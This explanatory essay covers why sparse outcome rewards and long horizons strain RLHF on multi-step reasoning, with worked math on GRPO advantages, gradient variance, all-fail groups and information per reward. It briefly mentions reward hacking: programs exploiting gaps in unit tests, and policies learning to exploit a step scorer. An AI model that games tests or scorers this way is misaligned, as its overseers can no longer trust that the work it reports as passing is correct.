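# Why multi-step reasoning strains RLHF: sparse outcome rewards, long horizons and credit assignment

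## How RLHF scores a response, and what long reasoning changes

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model after its initial training on large amounts of text, so that its answers come closer to what people want. In its standard form, RLHF gives each finished response one score and makes the whole response more or less likely according to that score. This works well for a paragraph of advice but is less obviously suited to a forty-line proof or a program, where the model makes thousands of small decisions before it is scored and a single bad one can determine the score. Researchers disagree about how much this matters and whether training on such problems needs feedback on the intermediate steps.

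### The pipeline

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the prompt and everything written so far, it assigns a probability to each possible next token. The software picks one at random according to those probabilities, appends it, and repeats until the model produces a special token that ends the response. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions, and here the policy is the language model being trained. An attempt is one complete response (more often called a "rollout" or "trajectory" in papers).

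Most later work builds on the pipeline that Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used at OpenAI to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. It has three stages. In the first, the model learned to imitate good answers that contractors had written, on about 13,000 prompts. In the second, contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's own responses to the same prompt, for some 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairwise comparisons. From these comparisons the team trained a reward model, a separate network that reads a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and outputs one number, $r(x,y)$. For each pair, training minimizes

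$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big),$$

where $y_w$ is the response the contractor preferred, $y_l$ is the other one, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The gap between two scores is therefore a prediction about people: a lead of one point means that a labeler should prefer that response about 73% of the time. Nothing in this loss refers to any particular place in the text. A contractor may have preferred a response because of its second sentence, but the training data record only that the whole was better.

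In the third stage the policy answers prompts from a further set of about 31,000, the reward model scores each answer, and an algorithm named proximal policy optimization (PPO) shifts the policy towards answers with higher scores. Ouyang and colleagues describe this as a "bandit environment", after the slot machine: one prompt comes in, one response goes out, one reward comes back, and the episode is over. They also added a penalty at every token for drifting away from the model that came out of the first stage. The full reward for a response is then

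$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \sum_t \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})},$$

with $\beta = 0.02$ in their runs. The penalty is there because a policy that moves far enough from familiar text will find responses that the reward model overrates. Since it arrives token by token, it is easy to mistake for step-by-step feedback. It measures only how far the policy has moved, though, and carries no information about whether a token was any good.

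The pipeline worked. Labelers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

### From a score to an update

PPO belongs to the policy-gradient methods, which share one basic formula. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, builds his account of the subject on it. Summed over an attempt, it reads

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \sum_t A_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t).$$

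Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $s_t$ for the prompt plus the tokens so far, and $a_t$ for the token the model generated next. The gradient term is the direction that moves the parameters to make $a_t$ more likely given $s_t$. The advantage $A_t$, which multiplies it, determines how far to move the parameters and whether to move them in that direction or the opposite one.

The simplest choice for $A_t$ is the reward itself, but it is noisy. If all rewards are positive, each update makes the sampled attempt more likely, even if it was a bad one, and the policy learns only from differences in how large the increase is. Subtracting a well-chosen baseline reduces the noise, and it leaves the average update unchanged as long as the baseline does not depend on the chosen token. A natural baseline is the value, which is the expected final reward if the current policy continues from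 this point. The advantage then measures how much better the outcome was than expected.

Values can also be used for credit assignment, the task of working out how much each token or step contributed to the final result. If the reward comes only at the end, a token's advantage is $V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$, the change in expected reward that the token brings about. A routine token barely changes the expected reward, while a blunder lowers it sharply. Credit assignment would need only subtraction if the exact values were known, but in practice they have to be estimated.

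PPO does it with another network, usually about as large as the policy, that predicts the value at each token. *DeepSeekMath*, a report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, proposed to drop that network. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) gives two reasons: the network costs a great deal of memory and computation, and because the reward model usually scores only the last token, it is hard to train a value estimate that is accurate at all the earlier ones. The replacement, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples a group of $G$ attempts at the same problem and compares them with each other. An attempt with reward $r_i$ gets the advantage

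$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\mathrm{SD}},$$

where $\bar r$ is the group's average reward and SD is the standard deviation of its rewards. Every token in the attempt receives that same number.

If two of eight attempts at a problem succeed with reward 1 and six fail with reward 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each token in the successful attempts then gets an advantage of +1.73, and each token in the failed ones gets −0.58. The group average serves as the estimate of the value at the start of the problem. GRPO doesn't estimate the value at any later point, so in a failed attempt, a correct first line and the mistake six lines later that made it fail both get −0.58. If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the group provides no learning signal. The method is crude, but it produced gains from the start. With 64 attempts per question and a limit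 of 1,024 tokens, it raised the score of DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, from 46.8% to 51.7%.

The rewards in these examples are outcome rewards, meaning a single score for a finished attempt. A process reward instead scores each intermediate step, a self-contained piece of reasoning such as one line of a derivation. GRPO can use either kind, so dropping the value network does not in itself limit training to outcome rewards. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a version in which a process reward model (PRM), a network trained to score steps, scores every step of every response in the group. Each token's advantage is then the sum of the normalized scores for its own step and all later steps.

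### Why one score was enough for chat

Chat assistants have been trained successfully with a single score per response, even though that score is a blunt signal. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) tested whether finer-grained credit assignment helps in ordinary RLHF. It compared PPO with two simpler policy-gradient methods. One treats the whole response as a single action and uses a running average of past rewards as its baseline. The other treats each token as an action and learns a baseline for every partial response. GPT-4 judged each method's outputs against reference texts. On summaries of Reddit posts, the whole-response method won 70.7% of comparisons and the token-level method won 70.4%. On dialogue, the whole-response method was slightly ahead, by 37.9% to 36.4% with one base model and by 55.3% to 52.3% with another. PPO did worst each time, and making it rely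 more heavily on its value estimates for unfinished responses lowered its reward.

Ahmadian and colleagues attribute this to starting from a pretrained model, which already concentrates its probability on a few sensible tokens at each position. Updates are therefore much less erratic than they would be for a policy that starts from random behavior. This explanation seems right for their experiment, but the responses were very short. In the dialogue runs for which they report lengths, the averages ranged from 16 to 104 tokens depending on the method. The experiment is good evidence that token-level credit helps little when a policy writes a few sentences and a reward model scores them for general quality. It doesn't show whether the same is true for a derivation of 20,000 tokens.

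Chat is easier for RLHF in other ways too. A reward model outputs a graded score, so two responses to the same prompt almost never tie, and nearly any pair of samples contains a usable difference. Tone and relevance are properties of the whole reply, so if one reply is better than another, most of its sentences are probably a little better, and raising the probability of all of them together is roughly right. The replies are also kept short. Ouyang and colleagues capped InstructGPT's at about a thousand tokens.

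### Stricter marking and longer attempts

Mathematics, formal proof and programming differ in nearly all of these respects. One false lemma invalidates a proof, and one wrong index makes an otherwise correct program fail its tests. An early mistake usually makes later steps wrong too, even if they are done carefully. A score meant to reflect whether the result is right can therefore give little partial credit.

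The attempts are also much longer. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, puts the typical RLHF response at about 500 tokens. Reasoning attempts are about that long for grade-school problems and reach 30,000 tokens or more for hard competition mathematics. Lambert gives 10,000 to over 100,000 tokens per answer for the problems used to train reasoning models. The horizon, the number of decisions between the start of an attempt and its reward, is therefore roughly 20 to 200 times longer than in chat.

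The figures are larger still for agents, which are models that work over many turns and use tools such as a code editor or a browser. Zhang reports runs of 10 to more than 100 turns and 100,000 to more than 500,000 tokens, and cites one set-up that averages 64 turns and 131,000 tokens on SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs. Similarly, 98.5% of the 1,170 research-agent runs in *IdeaTrail* (2026) exceed 64,000 tokens when the count covers the full record.

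These totals mix tokens the model wrote with tokens it read. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of software tasks that take hours, reports a median of 7.6 million tokens per run and a maximum of 877 million. The model wrote only about 0.5% of all those tokens. Most of the rest was earlier context that the software resent with every call. At that share, the model would write about 40,000 tokens in a median run. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) reports 27,000 to 31,000 generated tokens for software agents after reinforcement learning.

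For credit assignment, the relevant count is the number of tokens the policy chose, since the policy-gradient formula applies only to those. By that count, many agent runs have a horizon comparable to that of a long mathematical derivation, and figures in the millions overstate the difference. But in agent runs, outside influences such as a tool's output or a changed web page can determine the result as much as anything the model wrote.

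### A fallible judge and a single number

Complaints about RLHF on reasoning tasks often conflate two problems. One is that the reward model may score a response wrongly. It learns what people prefer, and Ouyang and colleagues found that their labelers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. Their reward models predicted the choices of labelers from the training group with 72% accuracy, and those of labelers outside it with 70%. That is respectable for matters of taste but a poor basis for marking a proof, since a fluent and confident derivation can be false and a clumsy one correct.

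The remedy is to replace the preference score with a check wherever one is available. A verifiable reward is an outcome reward that comes from an answer key, a set of unit tests or a proof checker. *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes an open training recipe, named this approach "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards". In its experiments, a correct answer earned a reward of 10 and any other answer earned 0. For GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, the checking function extracts the last number in the response and compares it with the key. Training on about 30,000 checkable prompts raised the 8-billion-parameter model's GSM8K score from 84.3% to 87.6%, while the 70-billion-parameter model stayed at 93.5%. In a side experiment, adding the reward model's score to the check's reward gave a worse result on GSM8K than using the check alone. The reward model therefore seems to contribute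 mostly noise where a reliable check exists, although this was one comparison on fairly easy problems.

A response can pass a check without being right, for instance when a program exploits gaps in its tests. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes this as the only failure mode left once a verifier has replaced the reward model. That is fair as a statement about errors in the reward, but it leaves out the second problem, that even a perfect verifier gives only one score for the whole attempt. The GSM8K checker tests only the final number and returns 10 or 0, so every line of a ten-line solution gets the same score whether or not it helped.

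Fixing one of these two problems can bring back the other. The obvious remedy for having a single score for the whole response is to score each step, but outside formal proof there is seldom an answer key for steps. A process reward model (PRM) has to score them instead, and it is a learned judge that can be wrong.

### A problem of n steps

Suppose a problem has $n$ steps, the policy gets each step right with probability 0.8, independently of the others, and the reward is 1 only if all $n$ are right. The chance of success is then $0.8^n$. With the same per-step accuracy, it falls from about 10.7% for $n = 10$ to about 0.013%, or one attempt in 7,500, for $n = 40$.

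If the first $k$ steps are all correct, the value here is $0.8^{n-k}$. After any mistake, it is 0. With $n = 10$, the value rises from 0.107 at the start to 0.8 when one step remains. A mistake therefore lowers the expected reward by 0.107 at the first step and by 0.8 at the last, but the outcome reward is 0 in both cases.

All-or-nothing marking also makes attempts harder to tell apart. If a grader awarded one point per correct step, two attempts at the ten-step problem would get different scores 78% of the time. If the grader rewarded only complete success, their scores would differ 19% of the time. With forty steps, they would differ fewer than three times in 10,000.

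In real reasoning, steps vary in difficulty, and a model that notices a mistake can go back and fix it, so $0.8^n$ will often be too pessimistic. A wrong argument can also reach the right answer, which the example rules out.

Many researchers conclude from calculations like this that training on long problems requires feedback on the intermediate steps. Without it, they argue, thousands of decisions share a single reward, which is almost always zero on the hardest problems.

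Others answer that models such as DeepSeek-R1 learned to reason at length from a reward on the final result alone. In their view, training with enough attempts at problems of suitable difficulty will separate useful steps from useless ones, and scoring each step mainly adds a scorer that the policy can learn to exploit.

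## The argument that one score cannot show which step mattered

The argument for feedback on intermediate steps starts with how the policy gradient uses a reward that arrives only at the end of an attempt. The formula multiplies every token's term by the same number, so an update gives the step that decided the result the same weight as a line of filler. The careful version of the argument is that outcome rewards can still teach a model about individual steps, but each attempt carries so little information about any one step that learning takes more and more attempts as the reasoning gets longer.

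### One action or thousands

The whole response can count as a single action, or each of its $T$ tokens can count as an action of its own. The second description sounds as if it should give finer credit. With a single reward at the end it makes no difference, as the AI researcher Eric Jang shows in *AlphaGo Podcast Errata* (2026). The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the gradient of its logarithm is a sum:

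$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} S_t, \qquad S_t = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

The two descriptions then lead to these estimates of the gradient:

$$\hat g_{\text{one}} = R(y) \sum_{t=1}^{T} S_t, \qquad \hat g_{\text{many}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} G_t \, S_t,$$

where $G_t$ is the sum of all rewards from token $t$ to the end. If the only reward comes after the last token, $G_t$ equals $R(y)$ for every $t$ and the two expressions are identical. Subtracting a group average, as GRPO does, changes the number but still gives every token the same one.

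The two estimators differ once individual steps earn their own rewards. The one-action version multiplies each token's term by all the rewards in the attempt, including those that came before the token. A token cannot influence earlier rewards, so they only add noise to its update. The many-action version leaves them out and has lower variance. Jang published the note to correct an earlier podcast remark that had this backwards. In it, Jang also explains that laboratories still use one score because whether the tests passed is a property of the whole program, and nobody has a good way to score single tokens.

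### A failed attempt under one score

Suppose that in the ten-step problem from before, where the policy has a 0.8 chance of getting each step right, it gets the first six steps right and the seventh wrong. The reward is 0 and the average reward is 0.107, so every step receives an advantage of −0.107 (leaving out GRPO's division by the standard deviation). The exact change in expected reward at each step is quite different.

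| Step | Change in expected reward | Advantage under one score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.027 | −0.107 |
| 2 | +0.034 | −0.107 |
| 3 | +0.042 | −0.107 |
| 4 | +0.052 | −0.107 |
| 5 | +0.066 | −0.107 |
| 6 | +0.082 | −0.107 |
| 7 | −0.410 | −0.107 |
| 8 to 10 | 0 | −0.107 |

Six sound steps become less likely, even though each improved the chance of success, and the mistake receives about a quarter of the penalty it should. In successful attempts, pointless detours become more likely along with the steps that led to success. A failed attempt can also contain many more than six sound steps before the first mistake. Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026) found in *InT* that most first errors came after the fiftieth step.

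The update is still right on average. A correct first step occurs in 80% of attempts. Of those attempts, 13.4% succeed and give the step an advantage of +0.893, while the other 86.6% fail and give it −0.107. The average is +0.027, as shown in the table. A wrong first step gets −0.107 every time. Over enough attempts, the policy therefore moves towards the correct step, even though most of the updates that contain it move the policy away from that step.

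Steps that have no bearing on the result are harmless on average too. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, set out the identity behind this. At any position the probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1, so

$$\sum_{a} \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

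If a token's gradient is multiplied by a number that does not depend on the token, the resulting updates average to zero over many samples. *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (2025) proves a more general result. If a response's reward is the sum of its tokens' true rewards, discounted or not, then the response-level reward alone is enough to estimate the policy gradient without bias, whatever the individual token rewards are.

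The problem with a single score is therefore noise, not bias. GRPO's normalization, which divides by the group's standard deviation and by the length of the response, does introduce small biases, but they would remain if each step had its own score.

Noise still harms training, because the number of updates is limited and they all change the same parameters. Failed and successful attempts at a problem share much of their wording, so penalizing a failed attempt can also make a successful one less likely. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) reports that GRPO's penalties on wrong responses sometimes lowered the likelihood of correct ones or kept it from rising much. Reducing the penalty on the tokens most responsible for this effect improved results on mathematics. The models had only 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, but this is fairly direct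 evidence that distinguishing between tokens in a failed attempt can help.

### How the noise grows with length

The variance of the one-score estimate, as Jang expands it, is

$$\operatorname{Var}\Big(R\sum_{t=1}^{T} S_t\Big) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \operatorname{Var}(R S_t) + 2\sum_{i<j} \operatorname{Cov}(R S_i, R S_j).$$

An attempt of $T$ tokens has $T$ variance terms and $T(T-1)/2$ covariance terms, so an attempt of 10,000 tokens has almost 50 million covariance terms. If the covariances were all positive and of similar size, the total variance would grow with the square of the length. People sometimes quote this quadratic growth as a property of long-horizon training.

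Quadratic growth is only the worst case. Given the text so far, $S_t$ averages to zero, by the identity above. It still averages to zero when multiplied by the gradient of any earlier token, so the $S_t$ are uncorrelated with one another. Only the reward, which multiplies them all, can introduce a correlation. Growth would be quadratic only if gradients at distant positions systematically pointed the same way in the attempts that earn a reward.

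Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017) argue in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* that in hard problems the reward depends only weakly on any single action, and that the gradient's variance then grows nearly linearly with $T$. He, Luo and colleagues (2025) report consistent measurements in *VL Norm*. They sampled 128 responses to one mathematics question from a language model with 7 billion parameters and computed how far each response's gradient lay from the average. In the attention weights of the last layer, the squared distance rose in proportion to the length of the response. One question is a small sample, but I know of no theoretical reason to expect faster growth in ordinary text.

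Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Optimal Token Baseline*, compare linear growth in variance to a random walk, where an attempt 100 times as long has 100 times the variance and so ten times the typical error. They also show that even this growth can destabilize training. Models trained with group-average baselines often improved for hundreds of steps before the gradient suddenly surged and performance collapsed.

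### Signal and noise in the n-step problem

The effect of any one step on the reward shrinks as the number of steps, $n$, grows. An attempt with a given step right succeeds with probability $0.8^{n-1}$, and an attempt with that step wrong never succeeds, so the signal is the difference, $0.8^{n-1}$. The noise is the standard deviation of the reward, $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ with $p = 0.8^n$. Averaging over $N$ attempts divides the noise by $\sqrt{N}$, so reducing it to the size of the signal takes about $p(1-p)/0.8^{2(n-1)}$ attempts.

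| | Ten steps | Forty steps |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success, $p$ | 10.7% | 0.013% |
| Signal | 0.134 | 0.00017 |
| Noise | 0.310 | 0.0115 |
| Ratio of signal to noise | 0.43 | 0.014 |
| Attempts to see one step's effect | about 5 | about 4,800 |

These counts are rough estimates, and judging a step confidently would take several times as many. The important point is how they grow, by about a quarter with each additional step.

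Suppose that an infallible grader scores each step separately, giving 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The signal is 1, the noise is $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2} = 0.4$, and the signal-to-noise ratio is 2.5 whether the problem has ten steps or forty. For the last of forty steps, Jang's one-action estimator uses the sum of all forty scores, which lowers the ratio to 0.4, while the many-action estimator uses only that step's own score and keeps the ratio at 2.5.

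Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025), in *h1*, prove a similar relation for a simplified model of chained reasoning. With a reward only at the end, the gradient's signal-to-noise ratio (defined with squared quantities) is proportional to the number of attempts times the probability that the whole chain is right. Training directly on long chains therefore needs a batch that grows exponentially with their length. With a reward at each step, the batch only has to grow linearly. The result covers one family of training methods and doesn't rule out others that scale better.

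A result in the same paper weakens the case for step rewards. If training starts with short chains and lengthens them only as the policy masters each stage, the batch also grows linearly, even with only a final reward. In an experiment with a 3-billion-parameter model, training only on chains of five grade-school problems lowered accuracy on such chains from 3.6% to 1.5%. A schedule that began with single problems raised it to 9.8%.

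These calculations depend on how steps relate to one another, and the table assumes that they are independent. Motwani and colleagues tested that assumption on their chains of problems, in which each answer feeds into the next problem. Their model solved 82.8% of single problems. If the steps were independent, it would have solved 68.5% of two-problem chains and 56.8% of three-problem chains, but it solved only 35.1% and 20.1%. They attribute the shortfall to separate skills that chains require, such as keeping track of intermediate values, though some of it may come from the unfamiliar format.

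Self-correction has the opposite effect. If the policy notices and repairs half of its mistakes before they do harm, each step ends up right with probability 0.9, the chance of completing forty steps rises to 1.5%, and the number of attempts needed falls from 4,800 to about 220. If it repairs nine mistakes in ten, 45% of attempts succeed, but seeing the effect of one initial mistake still takes about 120 attempts, because each mistake now does little to reduce the chance of success. A single score is a poor guide to such mistakes, but identifying them also helps less, and the reward can reinforce the habit of checking instead.

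### What discounting and baselines can do

Discounting, the traditional remedy for long horizons, multiplies a reward by a factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, for every action between the choice and the reward, so that distant choices count for less. Salimans and colleagues credit it with much of the success of reinforcement learning on Atari games, where most moves have short-lived effects. They also note that it biases the gradient when effects last. The last line of a proof may depend on the first lemma, but with $\gamma = 0.999$, a token 10,000 places before the end would keep only about 0.00005 of its weight. Lambert notes that RLHF for language models sets $\gamma$ to 1, which means no discounting.

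A baseline that varies from token to token avoids this bias, but even a perfect one can penalize a sound step. In the failed attempt above, subtracting the exact value of the text before each step would correctly give the seventh step −0.410 and the steps after it 0. It would also give the sound sixth step −0.328, three times its penalty under the group average. This happens because the baseline depends only on what came before the step, and judging whether the step was right also requires the value after it.

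Those values are hard to obtain. PPO estimates them with a value network. VinePPO instead restarts the policy many times from points inside the attempt and counts the successes. Yang and colleagues think this repeated sampling takes too much computation to be practical for reasoning attempts.

Li and colleagues use a method that requires less computation. At each position, they average the group's rewards, giving more weight to attempts whose tokens have produced large gradients so far, and use the result as the baseline. They prove that the exact version adds no bias. In their experiments, groups of 4 attempts matched the performance of groups of 32, and training used over 65% fewer tokens. However, the method doesn't assign credit to individual steps. All attempts in a group share the baseline at a given position, so a sound token and a blunder at the same place in two failed attempts get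 the same advantage. The savings suggest that much of the noise can be removed without judging individual steps.

### Symptoms and rival explanations

If a single score is a serious handicap, its effects should show up in training. Yang and colleagues name several: rewards that level off early even when the policy is allowed to write long responses, responses that grow too long or end too soon, and frequent switches between approaches. All of these occur, but each has at least one other explanation.

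Early plateaus may come from how the loss handles response length. GRPO divides each response's contribution by its number of tokens. He et al. point out that this shrinks updates as responses grow, which slows learning later in a run. They changed only this weighting in DAPO, a variant of GRPO, and trained a 3-billion-parameter model on an arithmetic puzzle. The model needed 375 steps to reach the accuracy that had taken 1,000 steps before the change, still with one score per attempt.

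The same division by length may also contribute to the growth of responses. Under GRPO, a wrong answer of 10,000 tokens gets a tenth of the penalty per token of a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens, and Liu and colleagues argue that this trains the policy to write longer responses when it is wrong. When they removed the divisions by length and by standard deviation, responses grew less and wrong answers became much shorter, while accuracy held up. Every token in a response still received the same advantage, so spreading one score across all tokens cannot be the whole cause of the excess length.

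Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, think this account is incomplete, because the sum that the division scales down also has more terms when the response is longer. They point to the token that ends the response. In a failed attempt, that token receives a negative advantage like every other token, so the policy becomes less likely to stop there. This explanation is close to the credit-assignment argument, since the end token is penalized only because every token is. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) considers the length bias minor in GRPO, where gains and penalties roughly balance. It finds a stronger bias, toward shorter responses, in GSPO, a variant that compares the old and new policies over whole responses.

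The best-known measurements of premature switching come from *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). In reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1, wrong answers used 225% more tokens than right ones and switched approach 418% more often. Over 70% of the wrong answers contained at least one line of thought that could have led to the solution. That last figure may be too high, because language models judged each line of thought, and in a validation test they accepted about 18% of the bad ones. If such errors were independent, an answer with ten bad lines of thought would have an 87% chance of containing at least one that the judges called good.

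*SmartSwitch* (2025) also finds that premature switching is more common in wrong answers and on harder problems. Difficulty could produce both the switching and the errors, since a policy that cannot solve a problem may keep trying other approaches. Wang and colleagues raised accuracy without retraining by making switches less likely during generation, so the switching causes some of the errors. But they did not test whether training on a single score causes the switching.

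## The argument that hard problems return almost no signal

The noise in a single score averages out over enough attempts, provided that some of them succeed. On the hardest problems in a training set, every attempt often fails. All the attempts then get the same outcome reward, which gives no basis for favoring one over another, so the problems the policy could learn most from may contribute least to training.

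### Groups in which every attempt gets the same score

When every attempt in a group fails, GRPO's advantages are all zero, as in the earlier example with eight attempts. Such an all-fail group costs as much computation as any other but teaches the policy nothing. If a share $p$ of attempts at a problem succeed (its pass rate), a group of $G$ attempts is an all-fail group with probability

$$(1-p)^G.$$

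In the earlier ten-step problem, where the policy gets each step right with probability 0.8, about 16% of groups of 16 are all-fail groups. In the forty-step problem the figure is 99.8%, so only one group in about 470 contains a success. Increasing the group size to 64 only lowers the all-fail share to 99.2%. The share falls quickly once the policy has some success, though. For groups of 16, *I-SDPO* (2026) uses the same formula to get 18.5% at a pass rate of 10%, 2.8% at 20% and 0.3% at 30%.

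The update also gets no signal when all 16 attempts succeed, because the average reward is 1 and every advantage is again 0. A policy that got each step right with probability 0.99 would solve the ten-step problem 90% of the time, and a fifth of its groups would contain no failure. These all-success groups also waste computation, but on a problem the policy can already solve.

Together, the two cases are common. In *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO*, Koyluoglu (2026) had a 1.7-billion-parameter model attempt each of 37,970 mathematics problems eight times before any training. On 51.4% of them, it was right either every time or never. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that this waste is easy to overlook because the loss curve looks stable while these groups of attempts contribute no updates. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a strong correlation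 of −0.86 between the share of problems with no successful attempt and a model's relative performance. That correlation is weak evidence of harm, since a worse model will fail more problems whatever the cause.

### Whether a different algorithm would help

When every attempt fails, GRPO's group average makes the advantage exactly zero. A fixed baseline of 0.1 would instead give each failed attempt an advantage of −0.1 and move the policy away from it, but the average update would still be tiny if successes are rare. This is because the log-probability gradients average to zero over the policy's attempts, so the average push away from failures equals the baseline times the average push towards successes. In the n-step example, raising the accuracy of every step from 0.80 to 0.81 increases the chance of success by 1.4 percentage points for ten steps but by less than 0.01 points for forty, where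 even a noiseless gradient would be very small.

An algorithm can compensate for the size of the gradient by giving rare successes more weight. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that several popular methods differ mainly in this respect. With pass/fail rewards, each method climbs an increasing function $h(p)$ of the probability of a correct answer:

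| Method | Function it climbs | Weight on a change in $p$ | Weight at forty steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic policy gradient | $p$ | $1$ | 1 |
| GRPO, idealized | $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ | $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ | 87 |
| Training only on successes | about $\log p$ | about $1/p$ | about 7,500 |

These weights describe averages over very large groups. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) notes that the advantage of a rare success under GRPO's normalization scales as $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$, which grows without bound as $p$ approaches 0. In an actual group of 16, however, a single success gets an advantage of $\sqrt{15}$, or about 3.9, no matter how unlikely it was. All three methods also need a success before they can weight it. Davis and Recht conclude that if neither the model nor the engineer can produce correct answers, no policy-gradient method can make progress.

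The penalty for drifting from the starting model can add a separate obstacle. *SAGE* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that if the highest reward is 1, the probabilities that the starting policy and the best policy under such a penalty give to any set of responses differ by at most $(e^{1/\lambda}-1)\,p$, where $\lambda$ is the penalty's strength and $p$ is the starting policy's pass rate. With $\lambda = 1$ and a pass rate of 0.013%, even perfect optimization would leave the policy almost unchanged. But the bound matters little at the penalties people often use. For that pass rate, it restricts the policy only if $\lambda$ is above about 0.11, and InstructGPT's penalty was 0.02. With a weak penalty, the optimal policy can be far from the starting one, and the difficulty is finding the successes that lead there.

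### How large the search is

The number of possible responses is a poor guide to how often a trained language model will solve a problem, because the model gives most of its probability to a few sensible tokens at each position. With 100,000 possible tokens at each of 1,000 positions, there are $100{,}000^{1000} = 10^{5000}$ possible responses, and a policy that chose among them uniformly would almost never solve a problem.

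Entropy, measured in bits, describes how spread out those probabilities are. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) examined a million tokens of model-written reasoning and found that about four-fifths of them had an entropy below one bit. Most of the uncertainty was at a minority of "forking" tokens, where the reasoning could go in different directions. If the average is 0.3 bits per token, a 1,000-token response has an entropy of 300 bits, and the policy spreads most of its probability over roughly $2^{300}$, or $10^{90}$, typical strings. This number depends heavily on the assumed average. An average of 0.1 bits would give $10^{30}$ strings, and an average of 1 bit would give $10^{301}$.

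Even $10^{90}$ is far too many strings to try one by one, but the policy doesn't need a particular string. A correct solution can use different wording, define its variables in another order or take another route altogether. If successful attempts make up 10.7% of the policy's probability, as in the ten-step problem, then something like $10^{89}$ of the typical strings are successes and the policy will find one in about nine attempts. The expected number of attempts up to and including the first success is

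$$\frac{1}{p},$$

whatever the number of possible strings. For the forty-step problem that is about 7,500 attempts. Luck varies a good deal around this average. After 7,500 attempts there is still a 37% chance of having seen no success, and a 95% chance of at least one takes about 22,500.

Zeng and colleagues argue that the search space grows as the average number of options per step raised to the number of steps, while successful paths become a vanishing fraction of it. Their main example is the Andrews-Curtis problem, in which a solver must reduce an algebraic description of a group to its simplest form through a long series of legal moves. Many moves are legal at each point but few lead toward a solution, so a policy with little guidance on which to choose will waste most of its attempts. They add that this growth stops mattering if the starting policy assigns enough probability to promising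 paths to offset it. Pretraining supplies such a bias for many kinds of mathematics and programming, and $p$ measures how strong it is on a given problem.

### How many bits a pass or fail can carry

Information theory gives another way to measure the scarcity. The result of an attempt is informative to the extent that it was hard to predict. A pass/fail reward therefore carries, on average, at most

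$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. The maximum is one bit, at a pass rate of 50%. For the ten-step problem $H(p)$ is 0.49 bits, and for the forty-step problem it is 0.002. A success at the forty-step problem would be very informative, at 12.9 bits, but it happens once in 7,500 attempts, and each of the failures in between carries about 0.0002 bits.

An infallible grader that scored all forty steps separately would return up to 0.72 bits per step, or 29 bits per attempt, about 15,000 times as much as the outcome reward. This is the strongest figure for step-by-step feedback in this line of reasoning, but it depends on the grader being infallible and on later steps remaining worth grading after a mistake.

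The philosopher Toby Ord compared this kind of training with pretraining in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay published by Oxford's AI Governance Initiative. In pretraining, the model predicts each token of existing text and is then shown the correct one. Identifying one token out of 100,000 takes about 16 bits, or about 11 if the model already knows how common each token is. Ord estimates that this falls to about 3 bits per token late in pretraining, when context makes most tokens fairly predictable. For reinforcement learning on long reasoning, Ord assumes more than 10,000 tokens per attempt, based on the 12,000 to 23,000 that DeepSeek-R1 used per competition problem. A pass/fail reward then provides less than 1 bit per 10,000 tokens. For long agent tasks, Ord guesses that an attempt takes a million output tokens, which gives less than 1 bit per million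 tokens. Taken at face value, these estimates mean that pretraining provides at least 30,000 times as much information per token as reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, and at least 3 million times as much as on agent tasks.

Ord adds several caveats to these figures. They are ceilings, so a model may learn less than either one. A reward that gives partial credit can carry more than one bit, though Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from it. Bits also differ in value, because success at a task is nearly always worth knowing about, while the exact wording of a hasty online comment seldom is. Finally, the 3 bits include some uncertainty that no amount of training can remove, such as which surname a novelist is about to choose.

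A popular extension of the argument compares the two kinds of training at different pass rates $p$. If the answer is a single token, a learner shown the correct answer gains $-\log_2 p$ bits, while a learner shown only whether its own guess was right gains at most $H(p)$ bits.

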